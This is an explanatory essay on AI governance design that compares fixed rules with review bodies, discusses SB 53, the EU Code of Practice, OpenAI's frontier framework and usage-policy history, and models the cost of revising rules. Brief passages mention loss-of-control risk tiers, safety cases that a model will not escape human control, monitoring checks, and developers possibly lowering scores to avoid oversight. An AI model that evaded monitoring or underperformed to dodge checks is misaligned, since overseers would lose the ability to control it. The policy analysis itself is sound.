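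A review body still has the last word even when it publishes its reasons. Hart imagines a game with an official scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule, and the players can see when a ruling is wrong even if they can't reverse it. In a game of "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer decides, nobody could call a ruling wrong. A review body therefore needs a published aim or set of principles against which outsiders can judge its decisions.

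A company may also capture the body by appointing friendly members or replacing difficult ones. Fixed terms help if the company gives up the power to dismiss members over their decisions. But if management controls reappointment, members near the end of a term have a reason to please it, so the body or an independent committee should decide renewals. Fixed terms also give little protection if the company can abolish the body, so the company would have to commit by contract to keeping and funding it for several years.

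Guaranteed access addresses the worry that the company will withhold information from the body. Members need a right to see test results and internal documents, speak to staff without a manager present, and hear about plans before the company announces them. Most of Axon's AI ethics board resigned after the company announced a drone project without consulting it. The company would have to trust members with commercial secrets and accept a penalty, such as postponing a launch, if it withheld information.

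The objection about delay is harder to answer, because gathering facts and hearing arguments takes time. Small committees can handle urgent cases, and precedents can shorten familiar ones. Microsoft also reserves its sensitive-use reviews for a minority of projects. In the same year as the 450 submissions, it conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. For a new and serious case, a company still has to leave time in its launch schedule. A deadline for the body's decision can prevent indefinite delay, but if a missed deadline counts as approval, a company can get approved by supplying evidence too late for the body to read it.

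## The case for mixing the two and changing the mix over time

Fixed rules and review bodies fail in different ways, so many writers on AI regulation want a mix of both. They disagree about which requirements should be rules, who should write them, and whether the balance should shift as the technology matures.

### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers applied these principles, while governments urgently built the expertise to judge developers' efforts. As good practices emerged, the law would gradually become more specific.

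Without the close oversight, the first stage would amount to asking companies to behave well. Regulators would need powers to demand information and correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Before releasing a model, a developer might also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. The arrangement would at first work much like a review body with binding power, except that the reviewers would answer to the state.

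The proposal rests on the assumptions that the risks of the most advanced models are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. It also assumes that developers are best placed to invent better practices, but that their incentives don't match the public interest. Regulators are assumed to lack expertise and information, but to be able to judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Finally, the proposal assumes that the few companies at the frontier are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

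Schuett and colleagues admit that the mismatch in incentives could support either rules or principles. A company that would interpret a principle in its own favour may need a rule, but it may also look for loopholes in the rule.

A requirement can appear in legislation, in agency regulations, or in voluntary technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Each level adds detail to the one above, and a technical standard, despite the name, is often as detailed as any rule. To decide how specific a requirement can be, Schuett and colleagues ask how well people understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' incentives match the law's aim. Who should fill in the detail depends on each body's expertise and incentives, how quickly it can update its text, and whether a higher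 body can oversee it.

They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. For model evaluations, they would keep the requirement abstract at all three levels. Testers draw out what a model can do by trying different prompts, giving it tools or training it further, and the best method can differ between models. The developer's staff usually know the most about how to do this. A law could therefore require "adequate" testing, or go slightly further by naming the kinds of ability to test and requiring outside testers, without prescribing a method.

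Requirements to share information can already be much more specific than rules on testing, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Security requirements fall in between, because attacks on AI systems are still poorly understood but national security experts know a lot about spies and theft. A single law could therefore specify exactly what a developer must report about its tests while leaving the developer considerable freedom over how to run them.

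### If good practice never settles

The plan may never reach its second stage. If each generation of models makes the previous testing methods obsolete, regulators won't have a settled practice to write into rules. For this reason, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in 2024, replacing specific testing instructions in its policy with general ones.

American nuclear regulation also moved towards principles. According to Schuett and colleagues, regulators first imposed specific requirements on power plants, which the industry found burdensome and which failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began loosening its approach in the 1990s. But the early regulators knew more than the industry did, because the American military had developed nuclear technology first. AI regulators know less than the industry does, which makes it harder for them both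 to start with good rules and to supervise companies without rules.

If practices never settle, close oversight becomes a permanent cost. Whether a government can afford it depends mostly on how hard each case is to judge. In a hypothetical example, ten developers each submit four safety cases a year, and each case takes 500 hours to review. The total is 20,000 hours a year, enough work for about 12 full-time reviewers. If a proper review takes 5,000 hours, the regulator needs about 125 reviewers, all with skills that AI companies pay very well for.

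Some requirements can still become fixed while the models keep changing. A deadline for reporting an accident or a duty to keep records doesn't depend on this year's testing methods. The law will probably become more rule-like about procedure, while people go on judging whether each model is safe. This prediction is weaker than the one Schuett and colleagues make, but their recommendation to set the specificity of each requirement separately still works.

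### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to apply to large developers as companies, whatever the properties of any particular model. A company might come under the law once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount.

They argue, among other things, that compute thresholds become outdated and are becoming hard to define. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly would have escaped the compute threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. The case is harder if a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model that falls below it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model counts because the old one helped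 design it, and each American state might decide differently.

A law that covers the company avoids this question. It can also address dangers that don't come from any one model's properties, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging a safety system. And it applies during training, when a dangerous ability may first appear and the developer knows least about what the model can do.

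Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be, so their proposal fits well with that of Schuett and colleagues. A precise spending rule could determine which companies the law covers, while reviewers could judge what those companies did.

The spending line would still exempt a small company that reproduced a dangerous ability cheaply and cover a rich company with harmless models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, where each model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a line could separate these firms from the rest fairly cleanly for now. California's SB 53 adds a company-based test to its compute threshold, placing its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

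### Technical standards from private bodies

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) propose relying mainly on technical standards that companies, academics and civil society groups agree on among themselves. Adoption would be voluntary, but the government would punish companies that falsely claimed to follow a standard and would stop large firms from using the process to shut out competitors.

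They present this as a second-best solution. No institution can be expert, democratic, fast and cheap at once, so they compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice. Their best example is the EU's AI Act. Legislators spent over a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would serve one purpose. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for many purposes, and the legislators had to rework the draft.

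The Act fell behind again after it passed. The 2026 postponement of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those companies use in hiring, shows that statutes lag, as company policies do. But one reason for the postponement was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards for complying with the Act, so the delay is also evidence that standards bodies can't reliably move faster than legislatures.

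Competition can speed up standards bodies. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, grew frustrated with slow debates at the existing internet standards body and set up a new one with several browser developers. However, competition also lets companies leave a body because its rules are strict. Mueller and Yoo expect public anger and the threat of regulation to discourage companies from doing so.

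They also worry about who controls the result. In their example, civil society groups make up 15% of a standards body, and most of them object to a proposal. The body may still be able to declare a consensus if nearly everyone else agrees and members have made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Requiring consensus within each group of participants would prevent this but would slow the process down.

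The history of internet standards is encouraging mostly for standards that make products work together. A laptop that doesn't support Wi-Fi can't connect to most home networks, but an AI developer that ignores a safety standard saves money, and its customers may never notice. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that standards on bias may bring a company no immediate benefit. They answer that existing law already gives companies a reason to follow them, because a court may treat following an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care. They also rely on the government's threat to step in if private efforts fail. That threat is credible only if the government could regulate competently, and much of their case against regulation is that governments are too slow and have too few experts to do so.

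Timing is also difficult. In the 1980s many governments backed a set of networking standards that committees had designed in advance, but it lost to simpler protocols that engineers already had working. Mueller and Yoo conclude that standards bodies shouldn't standardise too early, which is close to the warning from Schuett and colleagues about premature rules. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when the worst outcome is an awkward network, but much riskier when the standard concerns biological weapons. They acknowledge that experimenting first could expose the public to avoidable harm.

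### Holding a company to a document it wrote

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI use safety frameworks that developers write themselves, and the law adds duties about following, publishing and revising them. The Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for models with systemic risk. Developers that don't sign it have to show this by other means.

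| | California's SB 53 | The EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety document** | Large frontier developers write, publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risk | Signatories write and follow a framework on systemic risk, and publish a summary where necessary |
| **New models** | The developer publishes a transparency report | The developer sends a model report to the Commission's AI Office and keeps it up to date |
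| **Review of the framework** | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| **Changes to the framework** | The developer publishes material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days | The developer records what it changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version |
| **Accidents** | The developer reports critical safety incidents to the state | The developer reports serious incidents to the AI Office |
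| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

A developer's framework might promise outside testing before it releases any model above a certain level. If the developer skips the tests, it breaks the law in California, because SB 53 requires it to follow its own framework. If it first deletes the promise and publishes its reasons, it may be able to skip the tests lawfully. The law thus mostly leaves companies free to weaken their commitments if they do so publicly. The disclosure is still useful, because journalists, employees and legislators can see the change and ask about it.

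European law makes such a retreat harder. The AI Act itself requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could decide that the weakened framework no longer meets the Act's requirements. The Code also expects a framework to be "state of the art", which is a standard in the legal sense, so it should become stricter as the best companies improve, without anyone amending the text. The possible fines are also much larger. At 3% of global turnover, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

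### OpenAI's procedure for changing its framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the Code. Under Section 7, the Safety Advisory Group, several department heads or the executive leadership may propose an update. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the company needs to make.

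OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. It then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. The heading of the section that describes this process refers to approval, but the text doesn't explicitly give either body the power to reject a change. Anthropic's board, by contrast, has to approve amendments to the company's safety policy.

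The 30 days run from the update, so OpenAI could loosen a requirement on the first day of a month, release a model under the new version the next day, and explain the change at the end of the month. It would have to report on the model at launch, so outsiders might notice the change, but section 7 gives them no chance to object beforehand.

OpenAI also commits to assessing the framework at least every twelve months. The assessment covers changes in the law, model capabilities and industry practice, as well as incidents elsewhere in the industry. If OpenAI finds that it has failed to follow the EU Code, it will write and carry out a plan to correct the failure.

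The framework is more specific about some risks than others. It divides biological and chemical risk into three tiers and describes each in some detail. The middle tier matches the "High" threshold that OpenAI already used. The framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, because OpenAI considers the field too new and thinks monitoring after release may work better. Most of the tiers for losing control of a model are "exploratory". Schuett and colleagues recommend roughly this pattern, in which each risk gets as much detail as current understanding allows.

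Even with the detailed tiers, someone must judge whether a model has reached one. Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs tests and compares the results with scores it chose in advance as signs that the model may have reached a new tier. Some tests can rule this out, but none can prove it. The company then looks at further evidence, such as the views of experts who have tried to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a new tier because it couldn't rule that out. Favouring safeguards when in doubt matters more as the evidence becomes harder to interpret.

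When it announced the new legal framework, OpenAI (2026) called its older *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go further than the law requires. The legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

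Keeping two documents lets a company go beyond the law without turning each extra promise into a legal duty. Companies might promise less if the law enforced everything they wrote. But keeping two documents also makes OpenAI's legal obligations less clear. For example, the legal document refers readers to an appendix of the older one for more detail on who decides about deployment.

### Thresholds that several developers share

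A company's own framework can't stop its competitors from going ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on risk prevention can keep up. Two months later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers share safety standards.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by the company and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits that change over time on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes the proposal as saying that passing each successive threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026),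 an AI-assisted summary from the site ai-today.org, explains that a developer that holds back alone loses ground, but if several follow the same rules, each knows what its rivals have to do. OpenAI said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this had hurt its competitive position.

Shared thresholds need a shared measure. Eight days before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. If the fragments that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

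perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a model gave the correct fragment a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction. To compare models fairly, developers would have to test them on the same text and allow for differences in how they divide text into fragments.

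Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient method, even without using more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a commenter from METR who was unsure it was exactly right but thought it much better than compute alone.

Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, and developers then add a great deal. Pachocki thinks the later techniques mostly harness intelligence that the first stage produced. Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to reasoning at the time of use, which they thought in 2025 was likely to contribute as much to a model's abilities as training compute. If they are right, two models with the same perplexity could pose quite different dangers. A perplexity threshold would also give developers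 a reason to score slightly worse, since they might then avoid extra checks. They could perhaps do this by leaving certain kinds of text out of the training data.

OpenAI's proposal doesn't set the first threshold or specify what evidence would pass the monitoring check. Until developers agree on who reviews that evidence and who can order a pause, they have only the outline of a rule. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for a starting point that is a few days old, but someone does need to decide when "evolving" limits may loosen. If the developers decide this together, they could all agree to move a threshold just as their models approach it. Elsewhere, OpenAI has asked governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, which would at least take the decision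 away from the developers.

### Vague duties and weak judges

A mix may also combine the worst of fixed rules and review bodies. A law could require developers to keep risk "acceptable" and leave that judgment to reviewers who aren't able to make it. The company would get official approval and the public would feel reassured, although nobody had established that the risk was acceptable.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a plan that many people in the industry favour. Under the plan, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors aren't convinced, development stops until the company has dealt with their concerns. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be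 dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to make unprincipled judgements about confusing arguments, under heavy pressure to let the company continue, and Westover expects them to end up approving dangerous models.

This bears on the main argument for starting with principles. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators can assess safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. That is often true. A bridge inspector can recognise a badly built bridge without being able to design a good one, but the inspector has seen many bridges stand and fall, and AI regulators have little comparable experience. Westover also doubts that an industry standard for safety cases would be easy to write. If that is right, experience with safety cases might not lead to rules either.

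The objection is weaker for less capable models. A developer can argue that such a model isn't able to help with a biological weapon, and auditors can test that claim. It is harder when the model does have the ability and the company has to show that its safeguards will hold. Westover adds that checking only deployments may come too late and may miss other dangers, such as thieves stealing a company's research, which could happen even if the company never released the model.

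One remedy is a rule that a company may not release a model unless the reviewers agree it is safe. Reviewers with limited knowledge could apply this rule honestly, because they would only have to admit that the evidence hadn't convinced them. The rule would hold back some harmless models, and it would work only if the reviewers could withstand the pressure that Westover describes. A regulator's staff may be reluctant to admit doubt if they hope to work for the company later.

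Lawmakers could also rely more on fixed rules until better judges exist. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a more rule-heavy approach may be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. They mention listing abilities that models may not have, specifying which training procedures are allowed, or even limiting the compute that developers may use. The first two would require lawmakers to know a good deal about what makes a model dangerous. A limit on compute requires less knowledge, but it would stop harmless research as well as dangerous research.

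## How the speed of change affects the choice

Rapid change in AI makes it harder to write a rule that lasts, but it also makes new cases harder to judge, so it doesn't automatically favour fixed rules or review bodies. A usage rule that goes out of date within two months may still be worth writing if it settles two million cases, while a release rule that lasts five years may be wasted effort if only three cases come up. Economists who study law have worked out how the number of cases, the effort of writing a rule and the pace of change affect the choice, mostly for statutes and courts.

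### Frequent and similar cases

Kaplow's 1992 analysis compares what a law costs to write with what it costs to apply. In an example from Kaplow's encyclopedia entry, lawmakers want to keep hazardous substances out of the water supply. They can set a standard by banning "hazardous" releases, or they can pay for studies and publish a list of banned substances.

Once the list exists, it is cheaper to use than the standard. A firm looks up a substance before releasing it, and a court looks it up afterwards. Under the standard, the firm has to study the substance and predict how a court would judge it, and the court has to hold its own inquiry. If a hundred firms use the same solvent, they may pay for a hundred studies.

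The list can also improve behaviour, because firms that can easily find out the law are less likely to avoid harmless substances out of caution or to release dangerous ones by mistake. A court applying the standard might draw finer distinctions than the list, but those distinctions affect the behaviour only of firms that could predict them.

Kaplow favours rules for activities that are frequent and similar, because the benefits come every time somebody uses the list. For example, many small businesses have to dispose of dry-cleaning chemicals and car fluids, and few of them could study the effects themselves. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, lawmakers might write detailed disposal rules for situations that never arise.

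The choice depends on how often people have to decide what to do, which can be far more often than they end up in a dispute. A ban may be useful even if an AI company rarely closes an account over it, since customers may have read it and dropped their plans. A large number of disputes doesn't by itself favour a rule. Courts hear many negligence cases, but some involve circumstances so unusual that nobody could sensibly have written a rule for them.

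Kaplow's analysis mainly concerns laws that penalise people for what they have already done. With a licence, the official decides before any harm occurs, so Kaplow thinks it may make little difference whether lawmakers specified the requirements in advance. Decisions about releasing AI systems resemble licensing in this respect, so a rule's main remaining benefit is that people needn't decide the same question repeatedly.

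### How much detail to write down

Kaplow disputes the common assumption that case-by-case judgment is more finely tuned than any rule, because that would require the people applying a standard to have almost unlimited time. Nobody commissions numerous expert studies for a negligence case over a modest sum. A jury that had to work out a fair tax payment from scratch would consider far fewer details than the tax code covers. A committee with one hour per model might likewise consider less than a long checklist covers. Fast change affects both when a company should settle the answers and how finely it should distinguish cases.

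In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. Diver compares three ways of deciding when airline pilots have to stop flying.

| Wording | Strength | Weakness |
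|---|---|---|
| No one may fly after turning 60 | Everyone understands it and can apply it at once | It grounds safe older pilots and may leave unsafe younger ones flying |
| No one may fly who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" | It is short and appears to match the real aim | People disagree about who poses such a risk |
| No one may fly who falls into a category in a set of tables covering age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on | It is objective and may separate risky pilots from safe ones | It is hard to use |

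All three kinds of rule have close equivalents in AI governance. A limit on training compute works like the age limit, a duty to keep risk "acceptable" works like the ban on unreasonable risk, and a long set of test scores works like the tables. Adding exceptions doesn't remove the conflict. An airline regulator could exempt older pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, which is perfectly clear but has little to do with flying. Handling exemption requests can also use up much of the time that a simple rule saves.

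Diver suggests choosing the wording with the greatest net benefit, after weighing how well people comply, how often the rule leads to wrong decisions, and what it costs to write and apply. A rulemaker can amend a faulty rule, but the amendment costs money and the errors continue in the meantime. Agencies with many cases tend to put more weight on the cost of applying a rule, and so prefer clear ones. In an earlier study of civil penalties at four American agencies, Diver found that the one with the largest caseload, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had the most transparent penalty standard. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect from Kaplow's reasoning.

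By the same reasoning, Diver expects looser wording in the rules for rare and complicated licences, such as permission for a new competitor to enter a market, than in those for driving licences, which officials issue in large numbers and which individually matter little to society. Releasing a new top model is more like the market-entry decision, and a customer's everyday use of a model is more like the driving licence.

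In *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Fon and Parisi include the speed of change in a model of how specific a law should be. They were writing about efforts to unify parts of European private law and built on Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). In their model, a law should contain less detail if it will soon become obsolete, and more if courts will use it in many disputes.

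A rule, and each detail in it, has to stay useful long enough to recover the cost of writing it. A detailed testing method that costs $100,000 to write and saves testers $10,000 a month loses money if new models make it useless within ten months.

Kaplow accepts that the prospect of change makes rules less valuable, but thinks they can still give useful guidance until somebody revises them. Tax codes are very detailed and frequently revised. A standard can change without an amendment, because the people applying it can start reaching different answers, but this makes it harder to predict. If a review body gradually became stricter about AI agents, the company wouldn't have to rewrite its policy, but customers might learn of the change only when the body refused their requests.

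A review body's past decisions also become less useful over time. Landes and Posner, in *Legal Precedent*, treat a court's precedents as a stock of capital that loses value as unforeseen conditions arise. A decision made two years ago about how chatbots may discuss investments could be a poor guide to regulating an agent that can move customers' money. The members can reconsider the question, but then the precedent saves them no time.

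### A model of revision and drift

A simple model shows how these costs interact. The model and its figures are illustrative and don't come from the papers above.

Suppose a company revises a rule every *T* months, at a cost of *R* each time. The rule settles *n* cases a month and costs *a* to apply to each one. Just after a revision, the rule makes no errors. It then drifts, so that the average cost of errors per case rises by *d* every month. By the time of the next revision, errors cost *dT* per case, and over the whole period they average half that amount. The monthly cost of the rule is therefore:

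*R*/*T* + *n*(*a* + *dT*/2)

If the company waits longer between revisions, it spends less on revising but more on errors. The total is lowest when the two monthly amounts are equal, so that *R*/*T* = *ndT*/2. Solving for *T* gives the best interval, and putting that interval back into the formula gives the lowest monthly cost:

best interval: *T* = √(2*R*/(*nd*))

lowest monthly cost: *na* + √(2*Rnd*)

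A review body costs *B* a month to maintain and *c* for each case, so a month with *n* cases costs *B* + *nc*. The model does not yet include errors by the body.

The cost of a revision, *R*, includes the expense of complying again as well as the drafters' time. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2007) considers a factory that installed a smoke scrubber to comply with pollution rules before a better and cheaper one came onto the market. A new factory should install the better scrubber. The old factory would have to pay to buy and fit it, and society would gain only the improvement over the existing scrubber. Shavell concludes that rules should change less often than they would if nobody had already complied with them.

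The argument applies only when complying with a rule requires a lasting investment. A company that built human review into its software would have to rebuild it after a rule change, but a company that inspects its logs every week could inspect them differently the next week. The cost of a revision also includes what others spend adapting to it. If an AI developer spends $50,000 drafting a new usage policy and 300 customers spend $500 each adapting their products, the revision costs $200,000 in total.

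*Grandfathering*, or letting existing participants keep following the old rule, avoids some of this cost. It makes sense for small improvements, but not where the old products are dangerous.

Diver notes that a rule becomes harder to make as more people have to agree on it and as their values differ more. A threshold that several AI developers share would therefore probably be harder to revise than one company's own threshold.

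### Releases and everyday uses

Suppose that revising the rules costs $200,000 and maintaining a review body costs $50,000 a month, whether the decisions are about releasing models or about how customers use them. The other figures differ greatly between these two kinds of decisions.

| | Releasing models | Customers' uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a month (*n*) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of applying the rule to a case (*a*) | $1,000 | 1 cent |
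| Monthly rise in error cost per case (*d*) | $100,000 | 0.1 cent |
| Body's cost per case (*c*) | $20,000 | $20 |
| **Best interval between revisions** | 2 months | 20 months |
| **Monthly cost of the rule** | $201,000 | $30,000 |
| **Monthly cost of the body** | $70,000 | $20,050,000 |

For releases, with costs in thousands of dollars, the best interval is √(2 × 200/(1 × 100)) = 2 months, and the rule costs 1 + √(2 × 200 × 1 × 100) = 201 a month. The body is much cheaper, at 50 + 20 = 70 a month.

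For customers' uses, *n* × *d* is $1,000 a month because each error costs little. The best interval is √(2 × 200/1) = 20 months, and the rule costs 10 + √(2 × 200 × 1) = 30. The body costs 50 + 20,000 = 20,050, nearly 670 times as much. Errors would have to build up about a million times faster for the body to be cheaper. Even if the estimate of drift is badly wrong, a company with a million cases a month needs rules for most of them.

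The result for releases is less robust. If the cost of errors rose by less than about $12,000 a month, instead of $100,000, the rule would be cheaper than the review body even with only one release a month. A small number of releases therefore justifies a review body here only if the rule also goes out of date quickly.

SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice require only an annual review of safety frameworks. If the company in the model revised its rules only once a year, the usage rule would cost about $33,000 a month, slightly more than the minimum of $30,000. The release rule would cost about $618,000 a month, three times its minimum. An annual review can therefore be sensible for one document and far too slow for another at the same company.

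If drift in the release case becomes four times as fast, the best interval between revisions falls from two months to one, and the rule costs $401,000 a month, roughly twice as much as before. If the company still revised it every two months, the rule would cost $501,000 a month.

These figures also assume that each revision is up to date when it takes effect. If drafting and approval take a month, every new version reflects the previous month's models. At the original rate of drift, this delay adds $100,000 a month to the cost of the release rule, however often the company revises it.

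A real review body makes mistakes too. Its original advantage in the release case is 201 − 70 = 131, or $131,000 a month. With one release a month, the body loses that advantage if its errors cost more than $131,000 per release on average. One $131 million mistake in every thousand releases would erase it. So the model supports a review body for releases only if the body is competent.

The company could also use both forms for customers' requests. If it sent one request in 10,000 to the body and left the rest under the rule, the body would hear 100 cases a month at a cost of $52,000. That would be worthwhile if the body's judgment prevented errors costing more than $520 per referred case.

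### What the model leaves out

In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997), the law professor Eric Posner criticises Kaplow's model for needing information that lawmakers don't have, and the same objection applies here. Lawmakers could commission studies to find the numbers, but deciding whether those studies were worth their cost might first require another study, and so on. If they already knew enough to fill in the model, they might know enough to write a good rule straight away. Posner observes that, in practice, legislatures and courts mostly imitate what came before.

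For AI, *d* is the hardest number to measure. To measure how quickly its release rule was going wrong, a company would have to know which decisions the rule was getting wrong, and it could then correct many of them. Posner agrees that models are useful for drawing attention to what matters, even when people can't measure it precisely. Rough guesses are good enough for the usage case, where the gap between the two costs is very large. They are much less reliable for releases, where a plausible change in *d* reverses the answer.

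The model also leaves out strategic behaviour. It treats drift as a result of technological change alone, although customers and developers may also search for gaps in a rule's text. Kaplow notes that specific rules can help tax evaders, and a published usage rule might likewise fail sooner if people can make money by evading it. A review body doesn't remove the problem, since applicants can mislead it.

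Irreversible harm is harder to represent. An expected error cost of $100,000 could mean a routine loss of that size at every release, or a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster that somebody has a 90% chance of stopping in time. A company can learn from routine losses and correct its rule, but a revision after a disaster comes too late for the victims. When such a disaster is possible, a strict rule with a wide safety margin might be worth its higher cost, and so might a body that can stop a release because of a danger nobody has listed.

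Finally, the model does not include the value of commitment. Rewriting the release rule every two months limits drift, but it weakens the self-binding argument, because a company under pressure may use a revision to allow what it already wants to do. Outside approval of each revision would help but would add cost. If it doubled the cost of a revision to $400,000, the best interval would lengthen to nearly three months and the rule would cost about $284,000 a month.

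## How acceptable-use policies have changed

OpenAI first judged its customers' uses one at a time, then moved to general rules as the number of customers grew. The changelog at the end of its usage policies has 14 entries from February 2021 to October 2026. Nine date from 2021 and 2022, when the company was still working out how to vet people who built products on its models.

### From approval to rules, and partly back

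The first entry, from February 2021, clarified that customers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements, and by November 2021 the document listed some uses that OpenAI would almost always approve and others that it disallowed. Staff still decided whether an app could launch, but developers could get a rough idea of the likely decision from the document. In March 2022 OpenAI reorganised the document around this process, which it called App Review.

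OpenAI stopped requiring prior approval for apps on 25 October 2022. Developers still had to submit their apps, but they no longer had to wait for an answer if they followed the policies. On 9 November OpenAI also dropped registration and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. It released ChatGPT three weeks later. App Review could hardly have handled the millions of users who followed, but the changelog gave no reason for the change, and OpenAI may simply have wanted to make the process easier for developers.

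Under the earlier approach, a reviewer could ask what an app was for before anyone used it, whereas monitoring catches misuse only once it has begun. Someone monitoring the text that passes through a model may also not know what the customer does with it afterwards.

OpenAI merged its separate policies on uses and on content in February 2023, and in October 2025 it adopted one set of policies for all its products. The 2025 text required prior approval for national security and intelligence uses. The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 also requires it for law enforcement uses and for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

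The new version also lists what OpenAI considers before granting an exception: who the partner is, what it wants to do, which safeguards would apply and how it promises to comply. This is much like App Review for a small number of important customers, and it fits the earlier cost comparison. But the policy doesn't identify who at OpenAI decides or require the company to publish the exceptions it grants.

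### Fewer entries, larger changes

Until November 2022, OpenAI added an entry about every 11 weeks on average. Since then, the average gap has been nine and a half months, even though models have improved greatly.

The rules might have become stable, since a ban on fraud or harassment doesn't need rewriting whenever a model gets better at mathematics. But OpenAI also started putting more into each entry. The October 2026 entry covers training other models on OpenAI's outputs, the protection of young people, high-stakes uses, national security and law enforcement, and the platforms that resell access. Some of these would probably have had separate entries in 2021.

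The new text differs from OpenAI's October 2025 version in ways that a reader of the changelog could easily miss. The old policy banned automating high-stakes "decisions" in areas such as housing or medicine without human review. The new one bans automating high-stakes "actions", which include transactions and submissions as well as decisions. The changelog describes this as clarifying "requirements for high-stakes uses". An agent that files a benefits claim for someone arguably makes no decision about the claim, so the old wording might not have covered it. The new wording does if the filing materially affects the person's access to the benefit. OpenAI had offered an agent that could act on websites since January 2025, almost two years before the wording changed.

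The rule on professional advice became narrower in one respect. In 2025 customers could not use the services for "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without involving a suitable professional. The 2026 rule applies to people "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice, so it is clearer that the rule does not cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease. It also adds a ban on suggesting that the AI itself holds a professional licence. Neither the changelog nor OpenAI's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), specifically mentions these changes. The ban on developing, procuring or using weapons is worded identically in both versions.

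Some edits get no entry. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company terms, detected changes to the policy page in May and June 2026. The May edit affected only the language menu and the June edit a single sentence, so there is no sign that OpenAI made major revisions without an entry in those months.

The entry for January 2024 is the most misleading. OpenAI wrote that it had made the policies "clearer" and added guidance for particular services, but it had also removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses, as The Intercept reported at the time. The policy still banned weapons and had a general rule against harming people. The shorter rule may well have been clearer, but it now allowed military customers to use the models for work such as logistics or cybersecurity. OpenAI said that it wanted simple universal principles and that some national security work fitted its mission.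 It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity.

The changelog therefore reliably shows when OpenAI changed its policy, but not what changed. The company links to the previous version, but readers have to compare the two texts line by line to find the changes.

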